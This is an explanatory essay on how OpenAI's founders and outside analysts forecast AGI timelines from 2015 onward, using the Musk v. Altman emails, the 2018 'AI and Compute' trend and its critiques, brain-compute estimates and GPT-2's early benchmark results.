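In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought it was very hard to know how close it was, because progress might look slow for years and then speed up suddenly. He called it sloppy thinking to assume that it was definitely far off. He argued for regulation in a second post in March, but gave no date for superhuman machine intelligence in either post.

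OpenAI's announcement on 11 December 2015 was just as vague. The founders wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. While they were drafting the announcement, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's budgets, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He put in about $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

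OpenAI published its charter in April 2018 and again called the timeline uncertain. It promised that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI gave no estimate of its own. A week before publication, the draft still defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable *creative* work. The final version dropped "creative", which made the definition harder to meet, since most paid work is routine.

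The founders became bolder later that year. In June 2018 Brockman testified to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives about how fast the computing power used in AI was growing, and asked the government to start measuring AI's progress. In November Sutskever told a conference in California that OpenAI had reviewed the past six years of research and concluded that near-term AGI was a serious possibility. This was much closer to what he had been writing in private, though he still didn't name a year.

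Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the press release, quoted by GeekWire, Altman said AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", but he did not say when it would happen. Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI would spend the money within five years, and perhaps much faster, on a system that could run an AI model the size of a human brain.

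### Musk and Sutskever in February 2016

In private, the founders were open about wanting to build AGI themselves. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory whose mission was to "create the first general AI". In a November email quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk called AI potentially the biggest near-term existential threat.

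On 19 February 2016, three weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Musk wrote that DeepMind's probability of "creating a deep mind" rose every year. He said it might not get past 50% in two to three years, but would likely pass 10%. He probably meant the chance that DeepMind would have built human-level AI by early 2018 or 2019, though he could also have meant its chance of ever doing so.

On the more natural reading, Musk's estimate was less extreme than it sounds. Shane Legg had given a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 in his 2011 interview. DeepMind did not succeed by 2019, but a 10% forecast gives that outcome a 90% chance. Musk added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his number may have been deliberately high.

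Musk had written that getting machines to form concepts didn't sound very hard. Sutskever replied the same day that concepts were only one of several problems. AI also had to learn from unlabelled data, carry skills from one task to another and keep learning over a lifetime, and it was "doing pretty badly with language right now". His main point was that "we lack key ideas". Computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought huge clusters of computers were well worth having but less important than ideas, which came from top people.

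### Why Sutskever thought hardware set the limit

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had largely reversed this order. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and the project needed far more computing power than expected. In June he told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman a long email headed "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) published. The argument runs as follows:

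1. People think a problem is hard if clever people have failed at it for a long time. But neural networks were one of the earliest ideas in AI, and they turned out to work once computers were fast enough. Past failures are therefore weak evidence that AGI is hard.
2. Breakthroughs in AI have come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model.
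3. The speed of the hardware therefore determines which breakthroughs are possible at any given time.
4. Hardware for deep learning would become ten times faster every year for four or five years.
5. Several key ideas were still missing, but with enough hardware researchers would find them.

The third step is arithmetic. A training run uses *C* = *R* × *T* operations, where *R* is the number of operations per second and *T* is the length of the run. If researchers will wait only about a week for a run, *C* can grow only as fast as *R*. For a long time *R* was roughly the speed of one machine, because nobody could make many graphics processors work efficiently on a single network. But Facebook had just trained an ImageNet model on 256 processors almost 256 times as fast as on one.

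If *R* grew tenfold a year, it would be 10,000 times higher by July 2021. A 12-hour overnight run would then use nearly 600 times as much computation as a full-length experiment of 2017, which took eight and a half days, about 17 times as long. Sutskever thought such a run might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm.

The historical evidence is the weakest part of Sutskever's argument. If researchers always choose models that take 7 to 10 days to train, then their failures take that long too, and the pattern reflects researchers' habits rather than what more hardware would achieve. Sutskever partly admitted this by calling it a statement about human psychology. He also compared computers to particle accelerators and said physicists would quickly work out the universe if they had a big enough one, but a bigger accelerator might also find nothing new.

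The hardware forecast was also far too high, at least for individual chips. Nvidia's leading chip of 2017 could do about 125 trillion operations a second of the kind neural networks need, and its successor in 2020 could do about 312 trillion. That is 2.5 times as fast after three years, whereas the forecast growth of ten times a year would have made it a thousand times as fast. Companies made up part of the difference by buying many more chips and training for longer. The largest language models have trained for months, which should have been unproductive according to Sutskever's rule. Researchers avoid losing track during such long runs by testing their ideas on small models first and predicting how a large one will behave.

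Still, his central claim has held up much better than the details. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from running fairly simple methods on far more hardware.

### The predictions, scored

Sutskever wrote that four things "should" happen within three years. He wrote that the powerful overnight runs could begin in four years at the earliest, and that finding the algorithm would take two to four more.

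| Prediction | Due | Met on time? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | No | Not met |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | No | Met |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | No | Largely met |
| Convincing chatbots, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly | Met by 2022 |
| An overnight run has a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest | No sign of it | No sign of it |
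| Researchers find that algorithm | 2023–2025 at the earliest | No | Not clearly met |
| The algorithm comes from agents competing in a simulation | 2023–2025 at the earliest | No | Looks wrong |
| AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware | None | – | Open, but looks too low |

None of the four three-year predictions clearly came true on time. Chatbots came closest. Google and Facebook both published fairly fluent ones in the first half of 2020, but people generally didn't find a chatbot convincing until ChatGPT. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed. The theorem took until about 2026. (In 1996 a program that did no learning had already proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open for about sixty years, so Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns.)

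Sutskever was wrong by about six years, a smaller error than that of the researchers in Grace's 2016 survey, whose date for a harder theorem milestone was about thirty years too late. He was right that AI would master all three kinds of intellectual work fairly soon. His worst mistake was expecting robotics, which remains unsolved, to be solved at the same time.

The AGI prediction is harder to score because "in as little as four years" gives only an earliest date. If we take the dates at face value, Sutskever was too early, since no system clearly met OpenAI's own definition of AGI by the end of 2025. A charitable reader could say that the predicted period has not begun, because hardware never sped up tenfold a year. On that reading, nothing could have proved him wrong, because he did not say how much computation an overnight run would need.

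Whether spending has exceeded the $10 billion limit depends on what one counts. OpenAI has since committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to GeekWire, but much of that will pay for answering users' questions rather than for building AGI. The largest AI data centres now cost more than $10 billion each, so just one would exceed the limit.

Sutskever also made several predictions that Musk could check within weeks. In June he expected to master the one-against-one version of Dota 2 in a month, and OpenAI's program beat top professionals two months later. On 20 July he wrote that players could no longer beat it with strange tactics, but in August they did. He expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube that September. This took until October 2019, and even then the hand usually failed on the hardest scrambles. He also promised to "completely solve" adversarial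 examples by the end of August. These are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that people read correctly but a neural network gets wrong. Researchers still haven't solved the problem.

### Self-play as the expected route

The algorithm was supposed to come from self-play, which AlphaGo had already used to improve. Sutskever called self-play "magical" in his June update. When an agent plays against its equals, its opponents improve as it does, so it always faces a challenge at the right level and nobody has to design harder exercises. The best strategy can be immensely complex even when the rules are simple, so Sutskever thought that agents would have to keep getting more intelligent, without limit.

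But agents in a game only have to become better at that game. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, could only play Go. Sutskever's team hoped that richer simulations would require broader skills, and was training simulated robots to wrestle and groups of agents to invent a language. OpenAI's five-player Dota program beat the world champions in April 2019, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games, but it did not become good at anything else.

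In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported after talking with Altman that OpenAI's Dota program was improving so sharply that people there worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. This account is third-hand. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a charter that called the timeline to AGI uncertain.

Google researchers published the Transformer, which led to today's systems, on 12 June 2017. Sutskever sent Musk his praise of self-play the same day, and he did not mention the Transformer then or in July. OpenAI published the first GPT a year later. By December 2018 Altman was telling Musk about "fast progress on language" and hoped to have short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. GPT-2 could write passable stories two months later, but a good dialogue bot took four years.

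### Brockman, Karpathy and Musk in January 2018

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that these people wanted to donate, or more strongly, to invest.

This is a claim about persuasion more than a forecast. "Can really happen" is compatible with a 10% chance, and Brockman did not say what probability he or the backers assigned to it. But he wrote as if AGI were a practical goal. He saw a "small but finite number of limitations" left in deep learning and a credible path through self-play, and he thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Those three years ended in January 2021, and researchers still have no reliable way to make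 an advanced AI safe. The ten years run until January 2028.

An hour later Musk also received a message from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom he had hired away in June 2017 to work on self-driving at Tesla. Karpathy strongly suspected that computing power would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" to reach AGI, whereas Sutskever had said only that fast computers were necessary. Karpathy argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that anyone could copy an improvement almost as soon as it was published, so an advantage in hardware would last but one in ideas would not.

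Karpathy concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, because he saw nothing else that might raise money on Google's scale within ten years. He expected Tesla to have working full self-driving in two to three years, which would fund OpenAI. He was wrong on both counts, since OpenAI got its money from Microsoft and Tesla drivers still had to watch the road in 2021. Karpathy had called Google an $800 billion company, and KTVU puts OpenAI's value in 2026 at $852 billion. He was probably right that ideas alone would not have been enough.

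Musk made his last and most extreme forecast in the emails in December 2018, when he gave OpenAI a 0% chance ("Not 1%") of mattering next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Ignoring that condition, the forecast gets the worst possible Brier score, because OpenAI did become a serious rival to both. But Microsoft's billion-dollar investment seven months later arguably met the condition.

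### What Microsoft heard

Musk had been much more encouraging about OpenAI when he talked to outsiders. In 2017, Microsoft was selling OpenAI computing time at a large discount, and Altman wanted much more. He told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the Dota project would lead to "major new breakthroughs" but would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (Sherwood News, 2026) quotes Nadella telling colleagues that, from what Musk was "telling everyone", OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. The emails run from August 2017 to January 2018, so Musk was saying this not long before he told the founders that they were certain to fail.

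The two opinions could both be true, since OpenAI could have been close to a breakthrough and still losing to Google. But Musk had reason to sound hopeful to Microsoft, and he had reason to sound gloomy to the founders because he wanted them to join Tesla.

Microsoft's experts were not convinced. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Microsoft declined to pay for the Dota project. According to GeekWire, Nadella later testified that Microsoft invested in 2019 because he and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, found OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. Scott had also become very worried about how far Microsoft was behind Google.

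### How far to trust the emails

Sutskever's July 2017 email was partly a request for money. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and Musk was OpenAI's largest donor. The argument that hardware decides everything supported that request. Brockman met Musk the next day and discussed whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit. Brockman and Sutskever also came to have a financial interest in the answer. Local News Matters reports from the trial that under their own proposal, each would have owned 11% of a for-profit company.

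Both sides in the lawsuit chose which documents to release. OpenAI published the July 2017 email, Musk's 10% and 0%, and Brockman's "≤10 years", all of which help to show that the company needed billions and that Musk knew it. The emails from Karpathy and Zilis came from the court documents. GeekWire describes the exhibits it read as a partial record that Musk's side had selected. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal and printed longer extracts, which also had gaps. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, describes OpenAI's lawyer answering a challenge to Brockman with two other sentences from the same journal entry. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

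The selection of emails probably distorts who wanted control more than what people expected. The case was about money and promises, so neither side had much to gain from showing that AGI had seemed near or far in 2017. The missing emails could still contain more cautious forecasts, and parts of the published emails are redacted.

Brockman was optimistic even in his journal, which he was not writing to persuade Musk or any other donor. In November 2017 he guessed that once OpenAI had the robot hand and the five-player Dota program, it would be a "totally diff world". But he also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that hardware was the main limit on progress, unless he meant money beyond the $150 million. He also wondered whether Musk believed his own warnings, asking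 why Musk wouldn't give up on Mars and spend the money on AI if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything.

The founders also put their expectations in writing when doing so might have harmed their interests. OpenAI's August 2018 term sheet advised investors to think of an investment as a donation, because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". A company would be unlikely to say this just to attract investors, though it may have appealed to some of them. Altman wrote in the covering email that he did not plan to take any shares, but might want some if it turned out that OpenAI would build something valuable other than AGI.

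The negotiations over control are the best evidence on timing. In August 2017 Zilis listed Brockman and Sutskever's conditions for a company led by Musk. They insisted that no single person should have absolute control of AGI, but they would accept Musk's control for the first two to three years. They are unlikely to have agreed to that if they expected AGI by 2020. Their conditions are consistent with the July email, in which the earliest date was 2023.

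## The 2018 finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

Ten months after Sutskever told Musk in private that hardware determined how fast AI advanced, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018). In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, a rule of thumb for computer chips, a doubling takes about two years. Apart from Shane Legg's graph of supercomputers, few forecasts of human-level AI had started from a measured trend. People disagreed about whether the trend in training compute made human-level AI look closer or further away.

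### What Amodei and Hernandez counted

They counted the additions and multiplications that went into training a single model, because they thought this was more closely related to the power of the best models than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. They had two ways to estimate it, and AlexNet shows both:

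1. **Counting operations.** AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one photograph. Each step is two operations, and working backwards through the network to correct the weights triples the total. Training went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times. Multiplying all this together gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by their count.
2. **Counting chip time.** AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at full speed, so they assumed a third of that. The result is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

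AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of training compute, according to Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. That is over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. This is consistent with the dates, since AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012 and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero about 61 months later, in October 2017. Amodei and Hernandez hoped their estimates were within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size would change the doubling time only slightly. If the rise was really 100,000-fold or 900,000-fold, the doubling time would be 3.7 or 3.1 months.

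OpenAI's post originally said 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves that wording and a caption giving the best fit as 3.43 months, so the correction to 3.4 only fixed the rounding. OpenAI also changed the Moore's law doubling time it used for comparison from 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise, to two years, which would have produced a 7-fold rise.

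The graph showed 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had been described in enough detail to estimate that compute. The trend therefore describes the projects that used the most compute. Amodei and Hernandez listed the Transformer separately, among important results that had needed little compute. It turned out to matter more than anything on the graph, but training it in June 2017 took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used that autumn.

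Faster chips explained only part of the rise. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large-scale ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. After that, new methods let researchers spread one project over far more chips, and companies were willing to pay for the extra hardware. In 2019 OpenAI added older systems going back to 1959 to its analysis. Their compute had doubled about every two years, with little change during the field's booms and slumps.

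### The argument for shorter timelines

Amodei and Hernandez gave no date for AGI. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon, and that it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Brockman went further a month later in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, citing the trend under the heading "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". He told Congress that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and that compute could grow substantially every year for at least five years. He didn't know whether this "incoming tsunami of compute" would be enough for AGI, and thought it unwise to be too confident either way.

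To get from the trend to an early date for AGI, you need four premises:

1. More training compute makes AI more capable.
2. Training compute will keep growing very fast for several years.
3. That is long enough to reach the amount a human brain uses while growing up.
4. With that much compute, researchers will soon find algorithms that use it about as well as the brain does.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made the general case for the first. Sutton found that over seventy years of AI, researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook theirs. Deep search won at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search and self-play won at Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs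 that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then went further in the same direction. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and not what people had already discovered.

Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week that AI still relied on human ingenuity. For instance, people designed the structure that lets networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a photograph. Sutton had also mentioned this structure, as one of the few ideas about vision worth keeping. Sutton's essay also gives only weak support to the second premise. He expected more computation because its price keeps falling, but the price was falling far more slowly than compute was growing. The 3.4-month trend depended mostly on companies spending more.

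### How much computing a brain does

Luke Muehlhauser had given brain comparisons very little weight in 2016 because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. They became more tempting once compute was growing about tenfold a year, since an estimate that is ten times too low then moves the date by only a year. There were three main ways to make one:

- **Compare a part of the brain with a program that does the same job.** The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina and image-processing software, then scaled the answer up to the whole brain. His figure is about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second.
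- **Count the signals.** AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* starts from how much information neurons pass to each other, then works out how fast a supercomputer that moves as much information can usually calculate. The answer is roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.
- **Simulate the cells.** A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and a realistic electrical model of one takes about 1.2 million operations for each second simulated. Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷. (Carey does the same sum and gets 10¹⁸, which seems to be a slip, but 10¹⁸ is also the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected.) Simulating the chemistry inside the cells as well takes about 10²⁵.

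The highest estimate is over 300 billion times the lowest. The simulation figures are probably too high, because thinking may take only a fraction of the computation needed to imitate every cell in the brain. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Joseph Carlsmith gave a median of about 10¹⁵ for the kind of brain model he took most seriously. Ten chips costing about $10,000 each could already reach that figure.

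A machine that can run a mind still has to learn, which takes far more computation. Coefficient Giving notes that AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. Carey accounted for this by estimating the computation needed to run a brain for eighteen years. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, that is 1,000 petaflop/s × 365 days × 18 years, or 6.6 million petaflop/s-days. This was about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's total, and if the trend continued, training runs would reach it in three and a half years, by about the end of 2021.

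Carey attached a condition, which is that the machine's algorithm would have to learn as efficiently as a person. Existing algorithms were much slower. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, and at an hour a game that is 285 years of play. A brain-sized learner that took 285 years instead of 18 would need 16 times as much compute, which adds another 14 months of the trend. Carey guessed that AGI might come on either side of that point. (A third milestone, simulating the whole evolution of the brain, was decades out of reach.)

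Carey also suggested a rougher check. The trend had gone from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in less than six years. Anyone who thought AGI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should therefore expect it to take more than six years, or until after mid-2024. AGI had not arrived by then.

### Carey on who would pay

The main point of Carey's article was that the trend would soon cost too much. The calculation is easiest in powers of ten:

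- Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 powers of ten a year.
- The price of an operation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or 0.25 to 0.08 powers of ten a year.
- The cost of the largest run was therefore growing by 0.78 to 0.95 powers of ten a year, which is tenfold every 1.3 to 1.05 years.

Carey estimated that the AlphaGo Zero experiment cost about $10 million in total. Carey assumed that a company would spend at most the research budget of Amazon or Google on one experiment, and that the US government would spend at most 1% of GDP, about what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak. The last row uses OpenAI's figure for the world's annual spending on computer hardware.

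| Who pays | Limit | Increase over $10 million | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 2,000-fold | 3.5–4.2 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 20,000-fold | 4.5–5.5 years |
| Everyone who buys hardware | $1 trillion | 100,000-fold | 5.3–6.4 years |

Carey's answers for the first two rows are a few months longer because the formula in the footnotes uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises per year, when it is actually the number of years per tenfold rise. Carey added three or four years in case specialised chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper, which gave an upper limit of about ten years.

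The last row is a problem for Amodei and Hernandez's claim that "absolute limits remain far away", though they acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend. Spending was far below those limits in dollars, but at this rate of growth a single training run would have used up the world's entire hardware budget by about 2024.

Carey was right that spending would not keep up. To stay on the trend, the cost of the largest run would have had to grow six- to ninefold a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, going from $10 million to $20 billion takes nearly nine years. Growth in compute therefore slowed long before anyone reached Carey's limits, which is consistent with the article because Carey had called them upper bounds.

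The limits now look too low. Epoch AI reports that the industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, although this pays for many data centres, which mostly do things other than train a single model. Epoch AI also makes a newer version of Carey's argument. The leading laboratories have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and once they have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Longer training runs, which have supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, may stop contributing even sooner. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months in about 2027, after which extending them further would not be worthwhile.

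Brockman was therefore wrong to expect in his written statement that the trend would continue. Carey also quotes him telling the hearing that OpenAI expected it to last "for the next 5 years". His more cautious claim, that compute could still grow substantially every year, was more accurate.

### Garfinkel on what compute had bought

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, accepted the measurements but thought they were, if anything, bad news for anyone hoping for AGI soon. People already had an opinion of how far AI had come since 2012, so if that progress had taken much more compute than they realized, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought.

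As an invented example, suppose that AI progressed by 100 points in the 62 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and that all of this came from compute. Someone who believed that compute doubled every 18 months would count 3.4 doublings in that time, worth 29 points each. Someone who used OpenAI's figures would count 18.2 doublings, worth 5.5 points each. If the fast trend continues for another 62 months, both should expect 100 more points, so the discovery doesn't change the forecast. If compute falls back to doubling every 18 months, the first person would still expect 100 points, but the second should expect only 19.

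Garfinkel pointed out that people usually read such data this way in other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but find new drugs at the same rate, nobody concludes that discoveries are about to speed up. He agreed that a brain threshold could support the optimistic reading, because faster growth would mean reaching it sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But someone would have to show where the threshold was, that compute would reach it before the money ran out, and that reaching it would be nearly enough for human-level AI. He doubted that anyone could argue convincingly for all three.

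This logic is hard to fault, and it means that the trend alone was a poor reason to expect AGI sooner. Garfinkel's forecast held up less well. He thought that if compute was the main driver, progress would slow fairly soon and people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come. Growth in compute did slow, but in the following years AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected.

The likely reason is that what a given amount of compute achieves depends on how it is used. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparison by Alex Lyzhov showing that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero could play Go, while GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, write stories and produce simple code. Garfinkel based his calculation on what compute had achieved up to 2018,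 when DeepMind had used the largest amounts on board games. Companies achieved much more when they used similar amounts on text. Compute was still essential to this progress. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from making them larger.

### Measuring the trend again

In 2021, Lyzhov compared AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 to argue that the trend had ended just as OpenAI announced it. About 31 months passed between the two systems, enough for nine doublings at 3.4 months each. Had the trend continued, GPT-3 would have used over 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it used only 1.5 times as much.

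Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom went on to found Epoch AI, collected data on 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had. They found a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. When they used only systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so their result agrees with Amodei and Hernandez's for the years both studies cover.

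The difference comes from what happened afterwards, which can be described in two ways. Either there was one trend, which slowed after 2017, or large companies began a separate and much more expensive line of projects in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, without much confidence. On that view, the compute used to train ordinary systems grew at about the same rate throughout, and OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it started with ordinary systems and ended with DeepMind's enormous Go programs. Epoch AI later found that two of these programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were enough to make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. It excluded them as atypical because most of their compute went into playing practice games. Even without them, compute growth among the ten largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

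Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the newest figure. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and computing performance per dollar spent on chips has grown 1.49-fold. Together these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute still comes from spending, as it did in 2018.

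| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | About 200,000-fold |
| Lyzhov, 2018–2020 | Over two years | Under 1.5-fold | Under 6-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | About 1,500-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold | About 3,000-fold |

After five years, growth of 11.5-fold a year gives about 140 times as much compute as growth of 4.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run in mid-2026 was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the 3.4-month trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in July 2025 would have been over 50,000 times bigger.

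### Passing the brain milestones

Even with the slower growth, AI training compute has passed most of the brain estimates. The table converts each estimate into the number of operations needed to run a brain for eighteen years.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Operations in 18 years | Largest known runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²² | Passed by 2017 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | Passed by 2023 |
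| AI Impacts, from signals | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Passed between 2023 and 2025 |
| Median of AI Impacts' collection | 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁶ | Nearly reached in 2025 |
| Simulating the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ | 6 × 10³³ | Far out of reach |

Training compute thus reached Carey's central milestone about four years late, and AI that clearly matches people at everything did not come with it. The fourth premise was the one that failed, or at least has not come true yet. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so they don't meet Carey's condition of learning as efficiently as a person. The milestone based on AlphaGo Zero's 285 years of play, which allows for slower learning, is about 9 × 10²⁷ operations. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest training runs will reach that milestone in the spring of 2027.

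## How GPT-2 was received as evidence in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word of web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs, and could translate and summarise a little without being trained to do either. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of the first GPT, with over ten times as many weights and over ten times as much data, so it also tested what size alone could achieve. Some people saw the beginnings of general ability in GPT-2, while others thought it didn't understand what it was writing.

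### Learning from the next word

The largest version of GPT-2 is a Transformer with about 1.5 billion weights. It takes in up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

*p*(text) = *p*(first token) × *p*(second, given the first) × *p*(third, given the first two) × …

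Training raises this product for text that people have written. To write something new, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

OpenAI wanted varied text of decent quality, so it collected pages from Reddit links that other users had given at least three points. This came to about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI left out Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it.

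*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) explained why predicting words might teach a model other skills. Web pages often happen to contain examples of a task. One page in the data quotes a Canadian politician in French, then gives the English after "which translates as". To predict the English words well, a model has to translate. In principle, a model that predicted all text perfectly would also do every task that the text demonstrates, since the answers are part of the text. But nobody knew how good a real model had to be before this became useful.

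### Scores on tasks it had not practised

The researchers tested GPT-2 without further training by giving it a text to continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, as people online do before summing something up. To get a translation, they showed it a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and the French translation, and then an English sentence followed only by an equals sign.

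| Task | GPT-2 | A simple method | A strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | – | Nearly 89, the human score |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 21.0, for three random sentences | 32.8 |
| Translating French to English | 11.5 | – | 33.5 |
| Answering trivia questions | 4.1% | 1.0%, for always giving the commonest answer | 30–50% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 50%, for guessing | 63.7%, the previous record |

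(The first three scores measure how far the output overlaps with human answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

The most impressive of the first four results was the reading score, which matched or beat those of three of four older systems trained on over 127,000 questions and answers. However, GPT-2 often took shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage. Its summaries were barely better than random sentences and muddled details like the number of cars in a crash. But the summary score fell by 6.4 points without the "TL;DR:" prompt, so the model had learnt something about what the abbreviation means.

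The translation result surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English pages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a 500th of what similar systems used. GPT-2 did much worse translating into French, scoring 5, slightly below a program that replaces each word separately. On the trivia questions, Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, got 14 out of 100, or 17 by a generous count.

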